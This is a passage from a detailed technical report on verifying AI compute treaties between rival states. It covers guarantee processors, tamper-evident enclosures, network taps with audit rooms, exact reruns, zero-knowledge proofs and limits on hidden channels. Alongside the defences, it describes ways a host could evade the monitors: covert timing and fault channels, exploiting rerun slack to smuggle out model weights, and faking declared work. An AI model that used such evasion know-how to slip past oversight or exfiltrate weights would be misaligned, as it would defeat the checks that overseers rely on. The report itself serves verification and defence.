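The most detailed design for a separate module is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing one or more AI chips and their memory in an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". This processor could read everything that enters or leaves the chip, as well as part of the chip's internal state. The design would be open source so that rival states could examine it.

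The most robust design puts the processor on the only path into the chip, so it does not have to rely on the chip's own reports of its work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers the network card the most promising place for outside engineers to add the processor. The card already carries the traffic between servers, and some data center operators install their own. It can also read the chip's memory, but those readings pass through other components that a skilled host might tamper with.

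The host's software would declare each operation as it happens, for example "multiply these two tables and store the result here". The guarantee processor would then recompute a random part of the results. The study suggests giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If the processor could recheck one operation in 192 and the host misreported 1,000 operations, the processor would have about a 99.5 percent chance of catching at least one. Rechecking shows only that the declared operations took place, so the processor must also read every instruction the chip receives to rule out undeclared ones.

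A full record would soon become too large, because 100,000 chips at 10 kilobytes per second each would produce a gigabyte every second. To check a limit on training compute, each module could instead keep a table with one entry for every chip that contributed to its data, and send the table with any results. The receiving module adds new entries to its own table and keeps the higher number where both tables list the same chip.

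Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A single running total would count A's work twice and reach 5,000. The table lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. At 28 bytes per entry, a table for a million chips takes only about 28 megabytes.

A host could try to evade the count by bringing in a half-trained model disguised as ordinary data. To prevent this, the module could accept outside data only with an auditor's approval or evidence that the data had existed for several months. If every run had to stop at 10^26 FLOP and the host had to wait three months before reusing its results, a project of 10^27 FLOP would need ten runs, and the nine waits between them would add more than two years.

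If the total is below the limit, the processor uses a private key that stays inside the enclosure to sign a statement confirming this. The inspector receives the statement but not the table. The host still has to certify the signature scheme because, as with simpler sensors, a rigged signature could carry secrets out.

### The enclosure

An attacker who opens the module could steal the signing key or feed the processor false data. One defense is to embed a conductive mesh in the enclosure's walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, and a detector responds by erasing the key, so the module can no longer sign valid statements. A battery keeps the detector working when someone cuts the power.

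If a treaty only requires verification of past work, the enclosure can be one that reliably shows signs of tampering, provided that someone inspects it. If the module also has to block forbidden work, the enclosure must disable the AI chip before an attacker can get around the rules. Such an enclosure is harder to build and creates a new risk for the host, since a fault could destroy an expensive chip.

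AI chips make both kinds of enclosure difficult. They give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape without leaving an opening for a probe. They also break down. When Meta trained one version of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions. Every repair that involves opening an enclosure is an opportunity to tamper, but if technicians aren't allowed to open it, the host needs spare chips inside.

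*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* found only four cryptographic devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard. Nobody has publicly broken them, but according to the paper, a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that security components would become more attractive targets once verification depended on them.

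### Who may update the rules

The parties will need to fix errors in the module's software and revise its rules as AI changes. Whoever controls the updates can decide what the module reveals and what it fails to detect. A FlexHEG processor would accept an update only if at least k of n designated parties had signed it, and the parties could set a higher k for major changes than for small ones.

In a treaty between two states, both should have to sign any update to the module. The host needs a veto because an update could make the module disclose more than the parties agreed, and the inspector needs one because an update could create a blind spot. But either side could also block an urgent security fix.

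With more parties, a state may lose its veto. If a rule change needs only four of five signatures, four states can make it over the fifth's objection. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect major states to insist on a veto, since a coalition could otherwise write rules that slow down the chips or models one rival depends on.

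Updates can remain voluntary if the module only issues statements, because each statement can include the version of the rules the module used. A module that enforces rules must make the host install new ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each version expire after a set time, such as three months, and that the chip then lock until it receives a valid update. But a state that refused to sign an update could then shut down everyone's chips.

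To prevent this, they would let some of the parties, such as a majority, extend the current version. But a few states could then agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for their own data centers. They also describe a worse case, in which a state finds a way around its own modules and then blocks any change to the rules that still bind its rivals. A verdict-only sensor avoids much of this danger if it cannot switch chips off.

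### Confidential computing and the manufacturer's key

Confidential computing lets a program run in a protected area of a chip or server, where even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter it. A related feature, secure boot, lets the chip start only with approved system software, normally software that the manufacturer has signed.

Remote attestation lets an inspector check from elsewhere what software is running. The hardware hashes the software as it loads and signs the hashes with a private key inside the chip. The inspector checks the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip, then compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

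The two sides of a treaty could approve a program that examines training records and outputs only "compliant" or "not compliant". The host would encrypt its records so that only this program, running on an attested chip, could read them. Baker and colleagues report that Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

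All of this depends on the manufacturer's honesty. A manufacturer that wanted to help the host cheat could certify a key that was really stored on an ordinary computer, which would let the host sign any statement it wanted. The manufacturer could also sign firmware with a hidden function or leave a weakness in the chip.

If China inspects an American data center that uses Nvidia chips, Chinese officials would have to believe that Nvidia, which is subject to American law, would never certify a false key at its government's request. If the United States inspects a Chinese data center that uses Nvidia chips, the American inspector has less reason to worry about the key, but China may fear that the chips will leak its secrets. With Huawei chips, the two countries' concerns are reversed.

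Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could revoke the manufacturer's authority to approve software and transfer it to someone else. This would address future updates but not a flaw already in the silicon. Attestation covers only what a chip ran in its protected mode, so the inspector also needs evidence that the host did not switch the mode off at other times. One suggestion from Baker and colleagues is a secure counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware.

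Physical attacks are a more immediate problem. In 2025, academic teams with physical access to servers defeated confidential computing on Intel and AMD processors, in some cases obtaining the keys that sign attestations. The manufacturers replied that these features were not meant to protect against such attacks. That is a reasonable answer for a bank that rents computers from a cloud company, but an inspector needs that protection because the adversary owns the building where the servers are kept.

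Work in 2026 has not removed these limits. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current versions are typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, whose weights occupy several terabytes of memory. At the workshop, Amean Asad of Confidential AI presented possible near-term solutions, and Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute described ways to detect tampering from the physical properties of AI hardware. The report concludes that attestations from hardware in an adversary's data center are probably not enough on their own against a state.

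### How rivals could come to trust a module

Joint trust is more realistic for a small, purpose-built processor than for a whole AI chip. AI chip designers prioritize speed and keep the details of their designs as trade secrets. A guarantee processor can be slower and simpler, and its designers can publish everything. They could start from existing open projects such as the OpenTitan security chip and seL4, a small operating system core whose code has been mathematically proven to match its specification.

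Publishing a design may not be enough to satisfy a suspicious state. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards whose designs were public. They suggest that rivals design the most sensitive parts together and justify every choice, so that a choice with no good explanation would stand out. They consider this especially important for the enclosure, because physical security is harder to prove formally than software.

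The two sides must then confirm that the factory made what the designers published, a step Baker and colleagues call hardware design attestation. A laboratory takes a random sample of chips, removes their layers one at a time and scans each with an electron microscope. It compares the scans with the published layout, then works out the circuit from the layout and compares the circuit with the written design. Chip companies already use these techniques to investigate failures and patent disputes.

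A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but laboratories could save time by examining a different layer in each of many copies. They could also scan only the security module. Even if the scan matched the design perfectly, that would show only that the chip follows the design, so the parties would still have to search the design for backdoors.

Random teardown is more likely to catch large-scale cheating than a few altered devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one finished device in 1,000. At that rate, the sample has a 99 percent chance of including at least one altered module if the production line has made 5,000 of them, a 63 percent chance if it has made 1,000, and a 10 percent chance if it has made 100. Hiding a large training run would require many altered modules, but a single one might be enough to smuggle out a model.

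Using more than one supplier can provide further protection. Each side could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the module would release a statement only if both processors produced identical output. As with paired classifiers, neither side could then falsify a statement alone, but the parties would need a rule for what happens when the outputs differ. They would also need an enclosure they both trusted, perhaps one side's enclosure inside the other's. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, duplicating the security hardware raises its cost from 5 to 10 percent of the AI chip's cost.

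Together, these measures address most of the objections to a manufacturer's key. A cheat would have to get a flaw past the joint designers, the laboratories and a processor that the other side built. But the measures require both governments to have access to production for years, and none of them can be improvised after a treaty is signed.

### What inspection can still miss

Academic researchers have published ways to alter a chip without changing the layout visible in a standard scan. Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about detection, citing research suggesting that carefully removing selected layers may reveal even very subtle alterations. Neither finding settles whether alterations could be detected under a treaty, because a state could keep its best methods secret. A state could also influence the joint design, for instance by pushing for an enclosure material with a weakness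 that only its own experts know about.

The RAND paper lists the research problems that it considers most important. Those in the table bear directly on secure modules and confidential computing.

| Area | What engineers still have to develop |
|---|---|
| System software | A way to identify a job's code, model and data even if the host disguises them |
| Hardware design attestation | A way to check that a scanned layout matches the written design |
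| Chip security features | Thoroughly examined open designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection |
| Adoption | Leading AI chips that include those designs |
| Analysis of network data | A way to confirm from the traffic between chips that a cluster ran only the declared job |
| Server enclosures | Suitable tamper-proof designs that factories can produce |

The record of existing security features gives little reason to expect quick success. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related hardware in 2024. Engineers can fix some firmware, but usually not a flaw in a finished chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This is a strong argument for a separate module, which the parties could replace without discarding the AI chip.

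### Cost and lead time

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* outlines a development project that would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is little compared with the cost of a large data center. Its estimates for the enclosure, the processor, the workload records and the rule checks add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, and sophisticated rules and combining the parts would take more. The paper describes adding 1 to 2 percent to a data center's cost as tolerable ordinarily, and up to 20 percent as tolerable if senior leaders support the system.

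Installation could take much longer than development. If the module fits existing servers easily, the study forecasts deployment within two to four years. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it. If chipmakers have to build the module into their products, they might need one to four years to change their designs. The new chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in leading AI projects, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

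The FlexHEG study called for large-scale deployment by 2027. That now looks unrealistic, because the 2026 workshop report describes many verification technologies as not yet ready for use at scale. A treaty signed soon would have to begin with cruder sensors or inspections.

### More detail, more code

A module can attribute computation to a particular model, which no meter on the building can do. With more software, it might also confirm that the host ran a required safety test or did not use a forbidden training method. Each of these checks adds code that both sides have to authenticate and certify.

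The basic software can be much smaller than Linux, which has millions of lines of code. Researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in Linux in recent years. Baker and colleagues note that a hypervisor, a program that keeps other programs isolated from one another, can have only tens of thousands of lines. At 200 lines an hour, one reviewer could read 50,000 lines in about six weeks. Two governments could repeat this review many times and try to prove the most important parts correct.

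The rule checks are harder to keep small. Adding up FLOP requires only a table and simple arithmetic, but to recognize reinforcement learning, a program must interpret many kinds of jobs, including those a host has written to confuse it. If the parties use a learned model for this, its weights could again contain hidden responses. They would do better to limit the first modules to a few rules they can define exactly, such as a cap on the FLOP behind each model.

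Even a small program in such a module is riskier for the host than the same program in a power meter, because a rigged module could reach the model's weights, while a rigged meter could leak only information it gets from the power supply. This risk is the main reason to prefer designs that only record hashes in the server and avoid a shared processor there. The inspector should not rely on the module alone. A separate power meter could reveal that chips were working hard while their modules reported them idle, so a host that had compromised the modules would have to defeat the meter as well.

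## Exporting hashes and judging later: network taps and the audit room

A secure module checks the host's work inside the server, where a rigged device could do the most damage. Several designs from 2026 put only a very simple sensor near the chips and do the checking elsewhere. The sensor is a network tap, which copies the traffic on a data link without interrupting it. It hashes the traffic and sends the inspector only the hashes, while the host keeps the traffic itself. If the inspector later wants to check the traffic that produced some of the hashes, the host brings the matching records to an audit room. This is an isolated set of computers in the host's building that examines the records and releases a short verdict.

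Cankaya has published the fullest version of this design as a working draft and asks engineers to point out its mistakes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the tap in more detail.

### Following one request

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot. The question reaches the data center encrypted, and a gateway decrypts it. The tap sits on the link between the gateway and the AI chips. The question travels in packets, each with a header, for addresses and bookkeeping, and a payload, which holds the content.

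The host could hide messages in unused parts of the headers, so a component called an active warden overwrites them. It sets padding to zero and fills fields that must be unpredictable for security reasons with random numbers. The two sides generate these numbers together, using the same kind of coin-flipping protocol they could use to train a classifier. The warden also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that the host can't hide messages in the gaps between them.

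The tap then hashes the payloads, one group of packets at a time. A group may contain the end of one customer's answer, the start of another's and part of a file, because the tap doesn't interpret the data. It also doesn't add a timestamp, since the last digits could carry a secret, so the host and the inspector each note when a hash arrives.

The number of packets hashed together affects secrecy. Chatbots often send their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each hash covered a packet with one token in a standard wrapper, the inspector could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a typical vocabulary and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a chip that tries 2 × 10^14 hashes per second could guess any sensible sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets together prevents this kind of guessing.

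The host has to store everything the tap hashed. If 100,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens per second, with about 200 bytes of formatting around every token, the host stores about 1.26 million terabytes a year. The disks would cost roughly €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put at less than 1 percent of the data center's cost. The host should need much less storage in practice, because it could compress the records or rebuild the formatting when needed. The host also writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to which job.

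Months later, the inspector might pick the hash that covers our customer's answer. The host then brings the matching traffic, the manifest entry and the technical details of the job to the audit room. The computers there hash the traffic and compare the result with the hash the inspector received at the time. They reassemble the question and answer, then rerun the declared model on the question to check that it gives the same answer. Other software, perhaps a language model, then checks whether the job broke any rules. If the audit finds no problems, the audit room releases only the hashes it checked. Otherwise, it can identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

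An audit can also end early. If the host cannot produce data that match the hash, it fails the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, the manifest may be false, the equipment may be faulty, or the job may not have been what the host claimed. If the audit room's computers disagree with each other, they release nothing and the parties investigate.

Unlike classifying workloads on the spot, judging later lets the parties change the rules or improve the audit software without touching the tap, and apply the new software to old records. A cheating host would therefore have to evade audit software that hasn't been written yet. But an inspector who discovers a forbidden training run months later may be too late to prevent the harm, so a treaty might still need faster sensors for the most serious violations.

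### Doing without a shared chip

Cankaya would have each side rely on its own processors, so the rivals would not need to find a chip they both trust. The only components both sides must trust are simple optical parts and enclosures. The most important is the fiber splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibers fused together so that light from one divides between them. It contains no circuits, and both sides can examine it under a microscope.

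The inspector supplies the processor that hashes the traffic, and a splitter on its outgoing fiber gives the host a copy of every bit the processor sends. The host has the same traffic, so it can calculate the same hashes and compare them. Any given traffic has only one correct hash, unlike a signature that includes a random number. If the processor were rigged to replace part of a hash with a stolen key, the host would detect the mismatch immediately.

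The tap could still send a hidden message through the timing or wavelength of its light. To prevent this, the host passes the signal through its own equipment, which converts the light into an electrical signal and then emits fresh light on its own schedule. The host's equipment could alter the hashes, so a second splitter sends a copy of the re-emitted signal back to the inspector's tap, which compares the copy with what it originally sent. This is a better defense against hidden timing signals than a relay that the inspector has to trust.

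If the inspector's tap detects that the host has altered a hash, it normally reports this through the host's equipment. The inspector would notice if the hashes stopped arriving, but Cankaya still lists a secure alarm channel among the open problems.

The audit room follows the same principle, and Cankaya cites CIVET and TRIS as precedents. The host, the inspector and a third party each supply a computer with different parts and software. Splitters feed the same data to all three computers, and their results must agree before anything leaves the room. The inspector's requests enter through a one-way link with only a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other.

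These computers should be simple enough for their owners to secure, but rerunning a large model takes powerful chips. Cankaya suggests that each party's small trusted computer manage a fast, untrusted commercial AI chip. The small computer gives the chip the inputs but not the answer the host claimed. A sabotaged chip then cannot fake a match, because it has no access to the answer it would need to produce.

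As with two classifiers that must both agree, the host's own computer could reject a correct finding. The disagreement would trigger an investigation, so the host could not suppress the finding entirely, but it could turn clear evidence of a violation into a dispute about equipment.

### What the audit room could leak

The audit room handles the most sensitive data in the system, including model weights, training data and customers' conversations. One of its computers belongs to the inspector. Cankaya warns that even a leak of a few bits could matter there. The room might need only three racks, so the host could guard it much more closely than a whole data center.

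Faults are the hardest leak to close. A rigged computer that has read a secret can leak it by not agreeing with the others, and Cankaya counts each such fault as one leaked bit. The leak can be larger if the inspector learns which check failed. At 3,000 checks a day, a fault could fall on any of about 1.1 million checks in a year, so its position carries about 20 bits. Fifteen well-placed faults in a year could encode a 256-bit encryption key.

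The parties could reduce this leak by releasing one combined result per day. The rigged computer would then need more than 70 faults in a year to send the same key, which should be well above any sensible limit on faults. Erasing the computers' memory after every audit would also help, because a computer that no longer stores the secret cannot produce later faults that reveal it. However, the inspector would learn less about an honest failure from a combined result.

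The parties would also have to choose between an audit room in every data center and a few shared ones. With a room in every data center, no sensitive records leave the site, but the host has more rooms to protect from the inspector's equipment. Shared rooms are easier to guard, but the host has to send sensitive records to them.

### How many records to check

The audit room can rerun only a tiny fraction of the host's work, but random sampling makes this less of a problem than it seems. If a share p of the records is false and the inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is

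1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,000 checks have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.999^3000). The table shows how this chance changes with the number of checks.

| Records checked | 1% false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day, and 3,000 checks would work as well there as in a much smaller data center. However, 0.1 percent of those requests is 17 million. Sampling can reveal cheating on that scale but would almost certainly miss a single forbidden request, so it suits a limit on large training runs better than a ban on asking a model for one dangerous recipe.

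The formula also treats all records alike, although one record could cover far more computation than another. A host might cover a large training run with only a few records and hope that the inspector never picks them. The treaty could prevent this by limiting how much computation each record may cover, or by making the inspector more likely to pick records that cover more.

The calculation also assumes that every check of a false record exposes it. If the audit software detected only half of the false records it checked, the chance of catching a 0.1 percent violation rate with 3,000 checks would fall from 95 to 78 percent. The inspector could restore the 95 percent chance by doubling the number of checks, unless the host knew which violations the software always missed.

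### Making reruns match exactly

A rerun is strong evidence only if rerunning an honest computation gives exactly the same result. Chips that add the same numbers in different orders can get slightly different results, which can change the word a model chooses. If the audit room accepts answers that are close but not identical, the host can hide messages in its choice among the acceptable words.

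This slack could be large enough to let someone steal a model. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from earlier experiments that a good approximate check still leaves about 0.1 bits per token unexplained. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens per second, that adds up to 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This rate assumes that the chips run at full capacity and that the host controls every answer, but it is why Cankaya and colleagues consider the slack the most serious hidden channel through the tap.

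*DiFR* (2025) describes an approximate check in which the inspector reruns the declared model with the same settings and random seed, then tests whether harmless numerical noise could explain the remaining differences. This check can expose a host that used another model or coarser arithmetic, but it must tolerate some noise.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the noise is not random at all. He ran ordinary inference software on rented Nvidia chips, and the results matched bit for bit when five things stayed the same:

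- the type of chip
- the model's weights, in the number format actually used
- the way the work was divided among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size, meaning the number of requests the chips process together

Only the batch size normally changes while a service is running, so the host would have to record one extra number for each step. The exceptions were a few programs, which the host would have to avoid, in which parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

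The audit room does not need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four types of Nvidia chip. In a test on part of the small language model Qwen3-4B, with a 4,000-token input, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. Each side of a treaty can therefore rerun the work on a processor from its own supply chain.

Imitating a chip is slow, but checking only a sample of replies keeps the computation manageable. Checking 3,200 replies of 6,000 tokens each, from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations. Three modern server processors could do the basic arithmetic in a day. Cankaya expects the imitation to multiply the computation at least tenfold, which would still require only a few dozen processors.

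Exact reruns can even expose hidden work. If the host secretly adds a request to a declared batch, the batch size changes, which often alters the last digits of the other results. But with some long inputs, the results were the same for different batch sizes, so a hidden request would leave no numerical trace.

The largest gap is training, because Cankaya tested only inference and training software more often adds numbers in an order that varies. Developers can avoid this, and he notes that leading ones already prefer repeatable methods. But nobody has yet demonstrated the same bit-for-bit check on a large training run with unmodified software. His imitation program also covers only models that use all their weights for every token, while most leading models use only some of them.

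A matching answer does not prove that the host's chips did all the declared work. Baker and colleagues describe a host that submits code with useless calculations and then skips them when it runs the job. The audit room still gets a matching answer, and the host gains chip time for hidden work. Baker and colleagues consider this harder to counter than a host that claims to have run a job more often than it did. The inspector could look for pointless steps in the code, but honest programs can be inefficient too.

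### Proofs in place of the audit room

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the audit room. The host would prove that its secret records match the hash from the tap and that the declared model turns the recorded question into the recorded answer. No inspector's device would read the records, which would remove the most dangerous leak in the system. Cankaya treats this as a second option until the proofs require less computation.

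Proving a model's run has already become much faster. One early system needed about an hour on 128 processor cores to prove one run of a model with 81 million weights. In 2024, zkLLM proved one pass over 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights in 803 seconds on a single A100 chip. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a model with 7 billion weights and found that producing the proof took 388 seconds and checking it took 2.4 seconds.

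That paper also presents a method that takes milliseconds because it replaces cryptographic assumptions with assumptions about how the model's internal values differ between inputs. Its proofs contain some of those values and can include weights, so the method is less suitable for a host with secrets to protect.

Other results from 2026 are harder to compare because they cover different tasks. *NanoZK* (2026) projects about two minutes for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, based on measurements of smaller networks. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a sample of a model's layers, and it was tested on a model with 70 billion weights, though only in a single run. In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which is meant for commercial model services, one part of a proof took 2.0 seconds and another took 12.5 seconds. These times are for separate components, not for a complete reply.

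Proofs of training have improved too. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 41 to 59 seconds to produce a proof and less than half a second to check it. It certifies the outcome of training, which takes much less computation than proving every training step, as some earlier systems in its comparison do. But a certificate of the outcome does not by itself show how much computation the host used, which must be known to enforce a limit on training compute.

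Even the slower times may be good enough for an audit. At 388 seconds each, 3,000 proofs would keep 14 chips busy for a day, a negligible share of a large data center's chips. Cankaya extrapolates from zkLLM's results that a model 100 times larger would need about ten times as long per proof, but those results only cover models with up to 13 billion weights.

So speed is no longer the only obstacle, and perhaps not even the main one. Most of these proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips round, so the proven answer can differ slightly from the real one. This gives the host back the room for small undetected changes that exact reruns remove. Cankaya considers proving the exact rounding an open problem. Standard proof systems also hide the weights but reveal the model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers, which a leading developer may want to keep secret. Finally,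 a missing condition in the program behind the proof could let the host prove something false.

### Limiting what hidden work can send out

All these checks concern traffic that passes through the tap, so a host could run a forbidden job inside the data center and try to smuggle out only the result. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* centers its design on this threat. The inspector's equipment records commitments to all the traffic, and the host must show that running permitted work on the recorded inputs closely predicts a randomly chosen output. A better prediction leaves less room in the output for a hidden message.

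Information theory gives a way to measure this. If the permitted computation assigns probability q to the token that actually appeared, the token contains −log₂ q bits that the computation does not explain. That is 1 bit for a probability of 50 percent and 0.014 bits for 99 percent. In the example with 200,000 chips, if the unexplained information fell from 0.1 to 0.001 bits per token, sending out a one-terabyte model would take almost eight months instead of about two days.

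The design offers three ways to do the rerun. The host's computer could do it inside an enclosure that the inspector controls, the inspector's computer could do it inside one that the host controls, or the host could supply a zero-knowledge proof. The first two are simpler than a room with three computers, because one side trusts the processor and the other trusts the enclosure. The design would also tolerate some imprecision, whereas Cankaya's system aims for a clear pass or fail. So far, there is only a sketched plan for a prototype of the design.

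Limiting output does not stop hidden work whose result is small, such as a one-bit answer to whether a new training method worked. Cankaya and colleagues consider a host that leaks data by faking hardware failures and choosing where to cut off each answer. At a realistic failure rate for 200,000 chips, this could carry about 1,000 bits a day, enough for short messages but far too little to send out a model. Their design also leaves traffic into the data center unrestricted, so the host could send instructions or data to a hidden job.

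Hidden signals might bypass the network, for example as radio waves, sound or changes on the power line. Cankaya would have the inspector install sensors that watch for suspicious radio or acoustic emissions from the servers. These sensors send the inspector only an alarm, so they are also verdict-only sensors, although they watch for leaks from the system instead of judging its work. Both sides would inspect them. Cankaya also proposes filters and jammers, and thinks that keeping hidden channels below a few thousand bits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At 1,000 bits per second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years.

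The inspector can also use a memory challenge, which involves filling a machine's memory with random data, then asking for pieces of it and allowing very little time for each answer. If the data fill all the memory, there is no room for a hidden model. An operator could cheat by storing the data elsewhere, but fetching them would take longer. Local memory responds in about 0.1 microseconds, while getting data from another server takes one or two. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can reliably detect this difference.

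### The exchange over Plan A

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* brought many of these ideas together in Plan A, the political plan it recommends. Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay the creation of superintelligence until 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal under which the two countries jointly regulate frontier AI development.

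Its verification proposals include cutting the fastest links between racks of chips, limiting traffic on the remaining links, wiping memory, and tapping and rerunning the traffic. A technical exchange after publication exposed several weak points, and some answers changed during the discussion.

A successful rerun does not show that the job was inference, because a training step can be just as repeatable as an answer to a customer. Asked about this, a contributor to the plan replied that the treaty would list approved inference programs and models, and the rerun would have to use one of them. This answer is convincing because comparing a program with a list takes no judgment. But somebody would have to approve each new program, and a developer may want to change its software every week.

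The critic also worried that hidden signals from the computer that does the reruns could reveal a valuable training trick. Such a trick may take only a few sentences to describe, so even 1,000 bits per second could be enough. The contributor agreed that this needed more work and added that the plan assumes more openness between the two countries than a stricter version would.

They also discussed why memory must be wiped if the inspector can verify everything that leaves. The contributor described wiping as a backup in case hidden signals get through. Wiping could also hinder training across slow links. At 10 megabytes per second, sending a full update to a model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes 28 hours. Developers can train with rarer, compressed updates, and a rough estimate in the exchange put the slowdown at only about tenfold. Frequent wipes would make this harder, because each rack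 would lose any progress it had not yet sent.

The sharpest disagreement was over zero-knowledge proofs, which the plan treated as requiring too much computation. In tests on very small models, the critic had found that proving a step took over a million times as long as running it. He argued that this might still be practical. If the host set aside 0.1 percent of its computing power for proofs, it could prove one token in a billion, with the inspector choosing which one afterward. The contributor accepted the point about sampling but thought that proving all the earlier text in a conversation might multiply the work by 10,000. The critic replied that the host could commit to intermediate results and prove only one step.

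But that solution would let a host falsify about a billion steps before it should expect the inspector to catch one. The critic had first counted only the visible token in each step, which came to a few gigabytes of hidden data. Counting the intermediate results as well, at roughly 30 kilobytes per step, raised the total to about 30 terabytes. The critic still found this tolerable, but it is enough for 15 copies of a model with a trillion 16-bit weights. The inspector would need to check far more often, or stop the intermediate results from leaving the rack.

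### What engineers have built

Most of the individual parts exist, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a complete system. The table separates working equipment and experiments from proposals.

| Part | Built or tested | Still on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Stock exchanges and security agencies use commercial taps; a Python simulation of the treaty version ran at 39 megabits per second | A hardware version with splitters, re-emission and hashing |
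| Active warden | Researchers at Rice University built one from a programmable network switch | A simpler version with its functions fixed in an FPGA |
| Exact reruns | Bit-for-bit matches for inference on several Nvidia chips | Exact reruns of large training runs |
| Audit room | Related systems that hold back a result until a second computer confirms it | A room with three computers from mutually suspicious suppliers |
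| Memory challenges | Early wiping experiments | A fast method that works across a data center |

The Python simulation was about 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link, which is common at the edge of a data center. This shows little about what dedicated hardware could do, since existing equipment already processes traffic at that speed for other purposes. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. That seems plausible, but a device that can withstand a hostile state would take much longer to test.

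The firm Amodo has compared how different kinds of taps affect signal strength, reliability and delay. Passive splitters divert part of the light, which may leave the signal too weak for the receiver to read without errors. Amodo is investigating whether they work under realistic conditions on links that carry 53 to 112 billion optical symbols per second.

The result will affect which treaties the taps can serve. For inference, the parties could put a few hundred chips inside one perimeter and tap only the slower links that carry questions and answers. In large training runs, thousands of chips exchange enormous amounts of data, so the inspector would have to tap the links between chips too, or draw the perimeter around the whole cluster and see less of what happens inside it.

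Amodo's first memory-wiping test was less encouraging. Wiping a whole rack, including its drives, took about 24 hours and appears to have left more than 100 terabytes of spare drive capacity untouched. The Plan A contributor suggested keeping the drives outside the rack, which might cut the time to about 43 minutes. Even then, the chips would lose 3 percent of their working time if the inspector demanded daily wipes.

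Like the other sensors, this equipment cannot find an undeclared data center. Even at a declared site, the tap that Cankaya and colleagues propose depends on guards and inspections to ensure that no second cable leaves the building.
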